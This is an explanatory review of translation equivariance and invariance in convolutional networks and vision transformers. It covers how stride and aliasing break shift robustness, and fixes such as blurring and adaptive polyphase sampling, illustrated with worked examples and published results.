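# Translation equivariance in image models and robustness to shifted objects

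## What translation equivariance is and how it is tested

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a word such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. If every example shows its object in the middle of the frame, a neural network may fail to recognize the same object near a corner, although a person would hardly notice the change. Whether it fails depends on how its layers combine pixels and on what its training images looked like. Much of the research on this question concerns translation equivariance. A network is translation equivariant if shifting the picture shifts the network's internal features correspondingly and changes nothing else.

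Gunasekar (2022), in *Generalization to translation shifts*, ran the test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. Gunasekar centred each training photograph in a 48-by-48 frame and filled the margin with the average colour of the training set. The network, a ResNet-18, is a common convolutional network with about 11 million adjustable weights, and it was trained without shifted copies. It labelled 90.85% of the centred test images correctly. Gunasekar then tested the images at all 289 positions in the frame, including the centre, and accuracy at the worst position was 81.82%. The drop of nine points was due to position alone, because every image stayed complete and at the same scale.

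The loss is surprising because convolution is the textbook example of an equivariant operation. In response to such results, some researchers want to build equivariance into networks more thoroughly, others would rather have networks learn it from shifted training images, and others hold that exact equivariance makes little difference with enough data.

### Equivariance and invariance

Let x be an image, T a shift, and f the function that a network (or one of its layers) computes. The function is equivariant to T if, for every image x,

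f(T x) = T′ f(x),

where T′ is a transformation of the output that depends on T but not on x. For translation equivariance T′ is itself a shift. Many textbooks write the same T on both sides, as *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) does. The separate symbol is useful when the output has a coarser grid than the input. *Symmetry-aware Neural Architecture for Embodied Visual Navigation* (2021) points out that the feature map then moves by the input shift scaled down. With features on a grid half as fine, two pixels of movement become one, and one pixel of movement has no exact counterpart at all. Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, deal with this by letting the half step round up or down.

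Invariance is the case where T′ is the identity, so f(T x) = f(x) and shifting the input leaves the output unchanged. Whether a system needs equivariance or invariance depends on the task. If a dog moves within the image, a program that marks the dog's pixels should move its marks, while a program that only labels the image should still answer "dog".

The literature often confuses equivariance with invariance. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, list translation as an invariance of convolutional layers, by which they mean that the layer applies the same rule at every location. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, partly blame this confusion for the common belief that the architecture of convolutional networks makes them able to recognise objects anywhere in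 an image.

### Why convolution is equivariant, and what the last layers do with it

A convolution slides a short list of weights, the kernel, along the input and takes a weighted sum at each stop. In one dimension, with x(t) for the brightness at position t and w(j) for the weights of a kernel that reaches k positions to either side, Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, write it as

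y(t) = Σ w(j) x(t − j), with j running from −k to k.

Now let T move everything d positions to the right, so that (T x)(t) = x(t − d). Putting the shifted image into the formula gives

Σ w(j) (T x)(t − j) = Σ w(j) x(t − d − j) = y(t − d) = (T y)(t).

The new output is the old output moved d positions to the right. The argument requires only that the kernel weight w(j) does not depend on t.

Applying the kernel (1, 2, 1) to the input (0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the output (0, 3, 7, 5, 1, 0, 0, 0). The third value, for example, is 1·0 + 2·3 + 1·1 = 7. Shifting the input two places to the right, to (0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0), shifts the output by the same amount, to (0, 0, 0, 3, 7, 5, 1, 0).

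Networks usually follow each convolution with a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. This function acts on each position separately, so it also commutes with shifts, as does any chain of steps that each commute with shifts. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (2019) proves this for a network that keeps every position of its feature maps. But most practical networks use stride, which keeps only every s-th position and breaks equivariance for most shifts. Equivariance can also fail at the edge of the image, where the kernel extends past the available pixels.

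A classifier still has to turn its feature map into one score per class. Global average pooling averages each feature over all positions before classification. In the example, the eight outputs add up to 16, so their average is 2. The shifted outputs are the same numbers in different positions, so their average is also 2. In general, Σ (T y)(t) = Σ y(t), because a shift only reorders the terms. Azulay and Weiss (2018) conclude in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that a network with a stride of one throughout and global pooling at the end responds identically to any pattern and its shifted copy, even if the training data contained nothing similar.

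Older designs instead flatten the feature map into one long list and pass it to a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position. If those weights are (0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the original example scores 3 + 7 + 5 = 15 and the shifted one scores 3. Training on objects at the left tends to produce weights like these. The training examples don't affect the weights at the right, because an example changes each weight in proportion to the feature it multiplies, and the features at the right were always zero.

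A fully connected layer can learn to imitate pooling by giving every position equal weight, provided that objects appear in all positions during training. *Tracking translation invariance in CNNs* (2021) measured sensitivity to shifts before and after the fully connected layers of a standard network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. These layers seemed to contribute more to invariance than the convolutional layers did. The network learns this tolerance to shifts during training, and its architecture does not guarantee it.

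*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) compares the two endings in VGG-16, an older network that ends in fully connected layers. The tests used 160 classes from ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs, with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction. Averaged over all shifts, the baseline's accuracy was 9 percentage points below its accuracy at the centre. The gap was 6 points when global average pooling and a single final layer replaced the fully connected block, and 5 points with pooled features from several depths. It stayed at 9 points in a variant that drew on several depths but kept a flattening step. Mean accuracy changed little (64% for the baseline, 66.4% and 63.6% for the two pooled versions). Pooling therefore removed a good part, but far from all, of this network's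 dependence on position.

### Inductive bias

The shared kernel and the pooling layer are both inductive biases, which are tendencies to favour some generalizations over others before seeing data, owing to a model's architecture or training procedure. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, 2025). Some such basis is unavoidable because the same data can fit different rules. For example, photographs of centred cats fit both "this shape means cat" and "this shape in the middle means cat" equally well. Battaglia and colleagues add that an inductive bias usually makes a model less flexible but lets it learn from fewer examples, and that a badly matched one can hurt performance by constraining the model too much.

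Biases also vary in strength. A fully connected layer from eight inputs to eight outputs has 64 free weights. The kernel (1, 2, 1) fills the same 8-by-8 table with three numbers repeated along the diagonals and zeros everywhere else, and training cannot change that pattern. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls this a hard constraint and contrasts it with a soft bias, which favours some solutions without ruling out the rest. For example, a soft bias could keep all 64 weights but penalise departures from the convolutional pattern. Training on shifted copies of images, a form of augmentation, also favours invariance without imposing it.

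### Patches, attention and position

Many current image models are transformers, an architecture that came from language processing. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, the version that most comparisons use. This model cuts the image into square patches and uses one learned matrix to turn each patch into a vector. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each holding 768 numbers.

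Self-attention then lets the patches exchange information. For each patch, the layer computes three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the patch's query with the keys of all patches, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values. If the queries, keys and values are the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and D is the number of entries in each key, the output is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V. The formula does not use the patches' positions, so swapping two patches swaps their outputs.

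Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned position vector to each patch vector so that the transformer can use the patch's location in the image. This is called an absolute position encoding. It makes the same wheel enter the network as one vector in the top left and another in the bottom right, so the model has to learn any equivariance during training. Relative position encodings, which depend only on the offset between two patches, are meant to avoid this. Dividing the image into patches also makes equivariance harder, because a shift by anything other than a whole number of patches changes what each patch contains.

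A multilayer perceptron is a stack of fully connected layers, with no convolution or attention. When these layers mix information across an image, they use different weights for each position, as VGG-16 does after flattening its feature map.

### Three ways to shift an image

"Shift" covers several operations, and results for one do not carry over to another.

A canvas shift moves a whole image or object within a larger frame without cutting any of it off. Gunasekar tests with canvas shifts, as do Biscione and Bowers, who place 50 by 50 pixel items on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels.

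A crop shift moves the crop window over a larger photograph, so pixels leave on one side and new ones enter on the other. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) resize each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window, and move the window. They prefer this kind of shift because it imitates a camera turning slightly.

In a cyclic shift, the pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Cameras don't produce such shifts, but they are mathematically convenient because no pixels are lost, the image always fits the frame, and equivariance can hold exactly. Some studies use cyclic shifts without calling them that. For example, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tile each image into a mosaic, move the mosaic and cut out a window of the original size, which amounts to a cyclic shift.

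The type of shift used in a test affects the measured consistency. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues designed transformers to be exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, and on ImageNet one of them gave the same label under two random cyclic shifts 99.98% of the time. Under crop shifts it did so 93.24% of the time, because the theory doesn't cover shifts that bring new pixels into the image.

Canvas shifts have a different weakness, which is that a network's training images may seldom include small pictures in black frames. Azulay and Weiss shrank ImageNet photographs, embedded them in a black frame and moved them by one pixel. A pretrained ResNet-50 changed its top label for 20% of the images. When they moved a crop window by one pixel instead, the same network changed its label for about 6%. The canvas shift changed more labels even though it removed nothing from the picture, plausibly because the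 network was not used to such framed pictures. Gunasekar raises this objection to such tests and therefore puts the training images in the same frame as the test images.

Test results depend on the size of the shift as well as its kind. Large shifts, from a quarter of the object's width to several times its width, show whether a network recognises objects in positions it was not trained on. One-pixel shifts show whether its answer is stable under a change too small to see. A network can do well on one of these tests and poorly on the other. In a small experiment on MNIST with global average pooling, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy fell and recovered periodically as the digit moved, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling step. A four-pixel shift could therefore reduce accuracy less than a one-pixel shift.

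### Measures of robustness

The most direct measure is accuracy at each test position. Researchers shift every test image by the same amount, count the correct labels, and repeat for the next amount. Plotting the results over the frame gives a map of where a model fails, which an average would hide. Gunasekar used a grid of 17 by 17 positions, and Biscione and Bowers used one of 19 by 19. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) plots accuracy against shift for digits that appeared in training at shifts of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 pixels. Accuracy fell rapidly outside that range without a component built to handle shifts, but the curve was nearly flat with one.

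Consistency is the probability that a random shift of a given size leaves the model's output unchanged, whether or not that output is correct. Shifman and Weiss describe it as the probability of a change, but their formula and figures give the probability of no change. Azulay and Weiss report how often the label changes, so their 6% corresponds to a consistency of 94%. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues compare two randomly shifted copies of an image with each other, while Shifman and Weiss compare a shifted copy with the original.

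Worst-case robustness is the share of images whose output stays the same under every shift in a given set, so it can never exceed consistency over the same shifts. A related measure is the share of images that are labelled correctly even under the worst shift. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) reports accuracy under random shifts and rotations, under the worst of ten random tries, and under the worst of a whole grid. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) calls the last of these grid accuracy. Searching a whole grid is practical because a shift combined with a rotation has only three parameters. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

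"Output" also needs defining. It can be the class label, or it can be the vector of features that the network passes to later tasks. To test the vector, Shifman and Weiss use it to retrieve the most similar picture from 1,300 others of the same class, and check whether the shifted image retrieves the same one. Their figures for a ResNet-50 under crop shifts show how far the measures diverge:

| Shift size (pixels) | Consistency, label | Worst case, label | Consistency, retrieved image | Worst case, retrieved image |
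|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 75.96% | 46.33% |
| 3 | 93.13% | 78.16% | 70.23% | 25.08% |
| 5 | 92.42% | 74.08% | 67.24% | 17.44% |
| 9 | 91.60% | 69.78% | 63.44% | 10.39% |

The same network thus scores from 46.33% to 94.50% on one-pixel shifts, depending on the test. The worst-case score is lower than the consistency score partly because it covers a larger set of shifts, which gives the network more chances to fail. The retrieval test is also harder because many of the 1,300 pictures in a class are similar, so a small change in the vector can change which picture is the closest match.

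### Accuracy without invariance

High accuracy at shifted positions does not imply invariance. Gunasekar gives the extreme example of a network with a separate cat detector for every pixel location. It would find cats wherever they appeared, though inefficiently, but its detectors could give different answers for a difficult picture. Similarly, a classifier might label 90 of 100 pictures correctly at the centre and 90 of the same 100 correctly in the corner. If it gives the same wrong labels to the same ten pictures both times, it may be invariant. If the ten errors in the corner are on different pictures, 20 labels have changed and consistency is 80%, even though accuracy is 90% at both positions.

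A model can also be consistent without being accurate, so a consistency figure means little without the accuracy beside it. A classifier that answers "dog" for every image has a consistency of 100%. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) reports a similar case in regression, the prediction of numbers from data points. Models were trained on one stretch of the input axis and tested on stretches further along. Most models without built-in equivariance got much worse. One model's performance stayed the same on periodic data, but only because it had collapsed to predicting the average everywhere.

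The formal definition is also demanding because it covers every possible input. Azulay and Weiss call a system fully invariant if it treats any pattern and its shifted copy alike, and partially invariant if it does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. A test on ordinary photographs cannot distinguish full from partial invariance.

### Trained and untrained positions

The remaining distinction concerns what the network saw before the test. A network trained on images of dogs all over the frame may well recognise a new dog in the bottom left corner. Biscione and Bowers call this trained invariance, and it requires generalising from some dogs to others but not from one place to another. They call it online invariance when a network can recognise an object in the corner after seeing it only in the centre, as people easily can. They think researchers have often credited convolutional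 networks with online invariance on evidence of trained invariance.

The paper's own experiments test whether a network can recognize familiar items in unfamiliar places. The network learns ten classes of item, always shown at the left edge of the canvas and halfway down, until it labels at least 95% of them correctly. It is then tested on the same items in other positions. Using new items would also have tested whether the network can handle unfamiliar examples, which is a separate question.

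In an intermediate case, a network is first trained on many other objects that appear all over the frame, and then learns a new class at only one position. If it recognises the new class everywhere, it has extended the tolerance to shifts that it learned from the earlier objects to the new class, although its architecture may not guarantee this.

With augmentation, a single experiment can test both trained and untrained positions. In Gunasekar's runs without augmentation, every position except the centre is untrained. Other runs randomly shift the training images by up to four pixels and test shifts of up to eight pixels in each direction. In those runs, good accuracy at three pixels shows only that the training worked, while good accuracy at seven shows that the network generalises to positions it was not trained on.

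## The case for building it into convolutional networks

The hope that architecture alone could make recognition independent of position is older than modern deep learning. In the early 1980s, Kunihiko Fukushima designed the neocognitron, a layered network for recognising characters that later inspired convolutional networks. All its layers were convolutional, and Fukushima inferred that the response of the last layer is "not affected by the shift in position of the stimulus pattern at all", in a passage that Azulay and Weiss quote. In his experiments, the output stayed the same when characters moved, changed size or bent slightly, even if the network had not seen those characters in training.

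If equivariance follows from the arithmetic of a network's layers, it holds for every image and doesn't need to be tested on each new kind. A network that learned to tolerate shifts from pictures of dogs and trucks might not tolerate them in X-rays or upside-down photographs, so it would have to be tested on those. A network with built-in equivariance should also need fewer training examples, because it does not have to learn about each position separately.

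### Fewer training examples

Counting shifted copies gives a rough estimate of how much training data shift invariance saves. A small CIFAR-10 photograph fits in 289 positions in Gunasekar's 48-by-48 frame. A fully connected layer receives these as 289 different inputs, but a shift-invariant network gives them all the same output. One labelled photograph is therefore equivalent to 289 labelled copies, and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs are equivalent to more than 14 million. This count exaggerates the practical benefit, since a network without built-in invariance can still learn something about one position from examples at nearby positions.

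In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) prove that convolutional networks need far fewer training examples on some tasks. This is hard to prove because a wide enough fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional network can. Training could in principle set the unneeded weights to zero and make the others equal across positions. Any difference must therefore come from the solutions that training finds.

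The proof uses a symmetry of the training procedure. Suppose a fully connected network starts from random Gaussian weights and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on a few examples. Each image can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. Rotating all training and test images in the same way in this space leaves the network's predictions unchanged, apart from chance variation. Such a rotation mixes every pixel with every other and makes the image unrecognisable. Since the network does equally well on these scrambled images, it cannot be using the fact that some pixels are neighbours.

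For example, suppose each image has d pixels, all zero except one at a random position, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that pixel. Because of the symmetry, the prediction for a test image can depend only on the training labels and on the image's inner products with the training images (each the sum of the products of matching pixels). With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of the test images have their nonzero pixel where no training image had one. Their inner products with the training images are all zero, so the network does no better than chance on them, and its overall error rate is at least 1/4. A convolution with a one-pixel kernel, followed by pooling, has only one weight to learn and needs only one example.

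The main theorem concerns inputs of 2d independent Gaussian numbers, with a label that depends on whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. Any learner with the rotation symmetry needs a number of examples that grows at least as d² to get its error below a certain constant. For a two-layer convolutional network, the number does not depend on d. The task does not test robustness to shifted objects, because moving the contents by half the length of the input swaps the two halves and reverses the label. The convolutional network also has a separate output weight for each half. Its advantage comes from sharing one kernel within each half, so the theorem supports equivariant early layers but does not address invariance of the whole network.

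A second task is closer to image recognition. Each image is a ring of d pixels, all black except for two white ones, and the task is to tell whether the white pixels are side by side or have one black pixel between them. A learner that treats the pixels as interchangeable needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of 1/4. This includes a fully connected network trained with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight, even though Adam lacks the rotation symmetry. With probability 1 − δ, the best-fitting two-layer convolutional network makes no errors after log₂(1/δ) + 2 examples. For a ring of 10,000 pixels and δ = 0.001, the first kind of learner needs at least 1,000 examples, while 12 are enough for the convolutional network.

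Li and colleagues compare convolutional networks only with fully connected ones. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, isolate the effect of the symmetry, but in a much simpler setting, which is linear regression. The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers. The true relation between inputs and outputs is linear and equivariant, and the outputs carry random noise with variance σ². One learner fits ordinary least squares to n examples. The other takes the same fit and averages it over all the shifts, which makes it equivariant. When n is larger than d + 1, averaging lowers the expected squared error on new data by

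σ² (F − E) / (n − d − 1),

where F is the number of free weights in an unrestricted linear map and E is the number in an equivariant one. For a map from eight inputs to eight outputs, F is 64, and equivariance to cyclic shifts makes E eight. With 20 examples the reduction, added up over the eight outputs, is 56σ²/11, or about 5.1σ². With 1,000 examples it is 56σ²/991, or about 0.06σ². The benefit is never zero while there is noise, but it shrinks as data accumulate. With fewer examples than inputs, averaging can help even without noise.

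Elesedy and Zaidi also prove a result that does not require a linear model. Averaging any predictor over the shifts lowers its expected squared error by exactly the mean squared size of the part that averaging removes. This result assumes that the true relation has the symmetry and that the inputs are equally likely at every position. Photographs violate the second assumption because photographers tend to centre their subjects. They can also violate the first, for example when a blue patch is more likely to be sky at the top of a picture and water at the bottom.

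### Changes after one-pixel shifts

Modern convolutional networks do not provide the invariance that Fukushima described. Azulay and Weiss tested six networks with published weights: VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 from Keras, and VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121 from PyTorch. They showed each network 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in pairs that differed by one pixel, and made the pairs in four ways.

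- They cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to fit the network, and moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- They shrank the photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it at random in a black frame, and moved it by one pixel.
- They did the same but filled the frame with weighted averages of nearby pixels from the photograph, so that it had no hard black edge.
- They left the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

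Moving a photograph by one pixel in the black frame changed the top label for 29% of images with the Keras ResNet-50, and for 11% and 18% with the two versions of VGG16. Moving a crop changed between 5% and 14% of the top labels from VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet121. People can hardly see any of these changes. The test applied one fixed change to every image, rather than searching for a shift that would fool the network, as adversarial tests do.

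A label can change just because two classes were almost tied. To check whether this explained the changes, Azulay and Weiss measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For the Keras ResNet-50 in the black frame, it changed by about nine percentage points on average, far more than near ties alone would produce.

They then trained simple classifiers on the features from intermediate layers of three networks. With features from early layers, a one-pixel crop shift changed fewer than 5% of the labels. The share rose with depth, which suggests that something in the successive layers gradually destroys equivariance.

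### How stride breaks equivariance

Stride is the main reason convolutional networks lose equivariance to some shifts. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every other value. A two-pixel shift moves the kept values to other kept positions, but a one-pixel shift moves them to discarded positions, and the layer keeps the values it previously discarded. Eero Simoncelli and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a system of convolutions and subsampling can be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of every subsampling factor.

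Strides multiply from layer to layer. Five layers with a stride of 2 have a total stride of 32, so exact equivariance holds for one in 32 horizontal shifts, or one in 1,024 shifts when the image can also move vertically. Azulay and Weiss put the total stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, which means exact equivariance holds for one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) reports the same pattern inside a VGG network. All layers before the first subsampling step were perfectly equivariant to cyclic shifts. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts that were multiples of two pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled that multiple.

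Zhang uses max pooling, which replaces each group of neighbouring values with the largest one, to illustrate the problem. Applied to pairs of values, it turns (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) into (0, 1, 0, 1). After a cyclic shift by one place, the input is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0) and the output is (1, 1, 1, 1). Global average pooling does not remove the difference, because the average rises from 0.5 to 1.

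Pooling does give the right answer under a condition that Azulay and Weiss call shiftability, a term they take from Simoncelli and colleagues. Let r(x) be the response of a feature at position x before any positions are dropped, and let the xᵢ be the positions that stride keeps. The response is shiftable if a fixed interpolation rule B recovers all its values from the kept ones:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

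Adding up both sides over all positions x gives

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The inner sum, K, is the same for every xᵢ because moving B along the image does not change its total. The left side sums over every position, so a shift does not change it. The sum over the kept positions equals the left side divided by K, so it does not change either. An odd shift still changes the individual features, but not their pooled value.

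By the sampling theorem from signal processing, a response is shiftable only if the samples are at least twice as frequent as the fastest oscillation in the signal. A row of values that alternates between 1 and 0 repeats every two pixels, which is too fast for a stride of 2, so the layer outputs either all ones or all zeros, depending on where the row starts. This is an example of aliasing. Sharp feature detectors have the same problem. If a detector responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, its feature map contains a single spike, which a stride of 2 either keeps or loses. A detector with a broader response spreads the wheel over several positions, so the pooled value can survive.

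Blurring each feature map before subsampling it would be enough in a network made only of convolutions, but nonlinear functions reintroduce the problem. Azulay and Weiss show this with a small example in which two signals contain the same spike, one place apart. They blur both signals with the kernel (1, 4, 6, 4, 1), keep every second value, subtract 5, and set negative results to zero.

| Signal | At the start | After blurring | After keeping every second value | After subtracting 5 and removing negatives |
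|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 (sum 1) | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 (sum 16) | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) |
| Second | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 1) | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 (sum 16) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (sum 1) |

Azulay and Weiss print 6 as the last nonzero value, but it should be 1 (6 minus 5), which doesn't change the conclusion. The sums agree until the nonlinear step, which depends on each value and not just on the total. A stronger blur does not help. Even after an ideal filter, which removes exactly the frequencies that are too high for the sampling rate, one sampled signal is a single 1 among zeros, while the other has two central values of about 0.64 with smaller positive and negative values around them. Both add up to 1, but subtracting 0.8 and setting negatives to zero leaves 0.2 in the first and nothing in the second. Whether a trained network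 is shiftable therefore depends on the weights it learns.

### Keeping every position

The simplest fix is to use no stride. Azulay and Weiss trained two networks on CIFAR-10 in the style of AlexNet, an early deep convolutional network. One used stride and the other kept every position, and both reached about 80% accuracy. The test photographs were smaller than those used in training and were surrounded by a black frame. Shifting them by one pixel never changed the prediction of the network without stride. This is the kind of guarantee that Fukushima had in mind, because it held for photographs of a size that was absent from the training data.

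Removing strides increases computation, because each stride of 2 reduces the number of positions that all later layers process by a factor of four. Zhang calculates that removing the strides from a VGG network multiplies the computation in its second to fifth blocks by 4, 16, 64 and 256. This is practical for the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10, but rarely for ordinary photographs. Another brute-force method is to run the network on every shifted copy of an image and average the answers, which takes 1,024 runs for a 32-by-32 image.

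### Blurring before sampling

Networks in the 1980s and 1990s often subsampled by averaging, which blurs the features a little. Max pooling later replaced averaging because it gave better accuracy, and researchers treated the two as alternatives. Zhang points out that max pooling has two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then dropping positions, and that only the second causes aliasing, so a network can blur between them. In the example above, taking the maximum at every position, blurring with (1, 2, 1)/4 and then subsampling gives (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) for the original signal and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75) for the shifted one. The two outputs still differ, but now have the same average. For a convolution with stride, the network computes the convolution at every position, applies the nonlinear function, and then blurs and subsamples.

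Zhang trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without shifted images and tested them with cyclic shifts. The original network gave two random shifts of a picture the same label 88.1% of the time. Adding a blur with five weights per direction raised this to 96.3%, and one with seven weights raised it to 98.1%. Accuracy on unshifted images also rose, from 91.6% to 93.2% with the five-weight blur and 93.0% with the seven-weight blur, which was unexpected because blurring removes information.

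Blurring also helped when an adversary chose the worst shift. The network with the seven-weight blur, trained without shifted images, did better on this test than the ordinary network trained with them. When both networks were trained on shifted images, the blur still raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on shifted images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

On ImageNet the effect was smaller. A five-weight blur raised ResNet-50's consistency under crop shifts from 89.20% to 91.31% and its accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04%. Doubling the network's depth instead raised consistency only to 89.81%. The gain from blurring may have been modest partly because Zhang left the first strided convolution unchanged, since computing it at full resolution would have taken too much computation. Otherwise, blurring added little computation. On CIFAR-10, even the largest blur made the VGG network only 12.3%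 slower.

Zhang also tried letting the network learn the blur, starting from the fixed weights. Accuracy stayed the same, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3% for the five-weight kernel. Training rewards correct labels on the training images but doesn't directly reward treating shifted copies alike. The result supports building this property in, even though the learned blur could have kept its starting weights.

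The method also helps when the output is an image that should move with the input. Zhang tested a network that draws building fronts from maps of where the windows and doors go. As the map moved sideways, the original network drew a given window with two bars, then one, then two again. With blurring, it drew the window the same way throughout, but very strong blurring made the pictures visibly worse.

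Blurring does not guarantee equivariance, for the reason the ReLU example shows. When Azulay and Weiss ran their own tests on Zhang's ImageNet networks, a one-pixel shift in the black frame still changed the label about 15% of the time, and crop shifts still caused many label changes in atypical photographs. Later work improved the filter. *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020) proposes a layer that predicts a separate blur for each location. *Frequency Pooling* (2021) proves that its pooling method is optimal for avoiding aliasing and preserves shifts in a precise sense. But the proof covers only the pooling step, and a nonlinear function after it can still break equivariance, as it does after an ideal filter.

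### Choosing which positions to keep

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) makes aliasing the same for every shift instead of removing it. With a stride of 2 in one dimension, a layer can keep the values at either the even or the odd positions. These two sets of values are called polyphase components. Shifting the input by one place swaps them, apart from a possible shift within each. Ordinary stride always keeps the even positions, whereas the paper's method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps the component with the larger norm (the square root of its summed squares).

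If the input is (0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and positions are numbered from zero, the even positions hold (0, 3, 0, 0) and the odd ones hold (0, 1, 0, 0), so the layer keeps the even ones. Shifting the input by one place gives (0, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0, 0, 0). The even positions then hold (0, 0, 1, 0) and the odd ones hold (0, 3, 0, 0), so the layer keeps the odd ones and its output is still (0, 3, 0, 0). A layer with ordinary stride would keep the even positions both times, and its output would change from (0, 3, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 1, 0). In two dimensions, a stride of 2 gives four components to choose from, and a stride of s gives s².

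The outputs for an image and its shifted copy are identical except for their position. The nonlinear step preserves this because it acts on each value separately. With global average pooling at the end, the network is exactly invariant to cyclic shifts by whole pixels, for every input and every setting of the weights. Chaman and Dokmanić measured a consistency of 100% before any training.

The rule can fail when two components have exactly the same norm. On ImageNet this happened for 2 of 50,000 images in one network that combined the method with blurring, and for 10 in another. The dimensions of the feature maps must also be even, because a cyclic shift of an odd-sized map does not simply swap the components. Consistency was 98.13% on CIFAR-10 images cropped to 30 by 30 pixels, which lead to odd-sized feature maps.

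The table shows results for a ResNet-18 trained without shifted images. The crop-shift column comes from separately trained networks with standard zero padding.

| Downsampling | CIFAR-10 consistency, cyclic shifts | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 consistency, crop shifts | ImageNet consistency, cyclic shifts | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 90.88% | 91.96% | 90.81% | 80.39% | 64.88% |
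| Five-weight blur | 98.19% | 94.28% | 95.13% | 87.88% | 66.85% |
| Adaptive polyphase | 100% | 93.97% | 95.12% | 100% | 67.05% |
| Both | 100% | 94.48% | 96.25% | 99.98% | 67.52% |

The polyphase method clearly outperforms blurring under cyclic shifts. The two perform equally well for this network under crop shifts, which the polyphase guarantee does not cover. The polyphase method adds no weights, but computing the norms made a forward pass of the ImageNet network 46% slower, at 11.88 milliseconds instead of 8.15.

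Chaman and Dokmanić also tested whether the guarantee holds for unfamiliar patterns by turning the CIFAR-10 test images upside down. Consistency fell from 98.19% to 89.21% for the blurred network and from 97.84% to 84.94% for an ordinary network trained on shifted images, but stayed at 100% for the polyphase networks. All the networks misclassified more than half of these images, so the polyphase networks often gave the same wrong answer however the image was shifted.

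The higher accuracy on normal images is weaker evidence for building equivariance in. When the ordinary ResNet-18 was also trained on shifted images, its accuracy rose to 94.33%, compared with 94.61% for a polyphase network with blurring and the same training. For ResNet-50, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 94.77% compared with 94.39%. Building in the property seems to have given the networks much the same information as training on shifted images, as Zhang suggests by calling it built-in augmentation. But training on shifted images did not make either ordinary network fully consistent, and their consistency stayed just below 98%.

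Researchers have since extended the method. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed norm rule with a learned one and keeps the guarantee. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) adds an upsampling layer for image-to-image tasks. It explains that the downsampling layer's output always moves by a whole number of positions, but that this number depends on which component the layer chose. In the example above, a one-place shift did not move the output at all, but if the 3 and the 1 trade places, the same shift moves it by one. Global pooling hides this difference, but a network that outputs an image has to undo it when returning to full resolution, and the upsampling layer does this.

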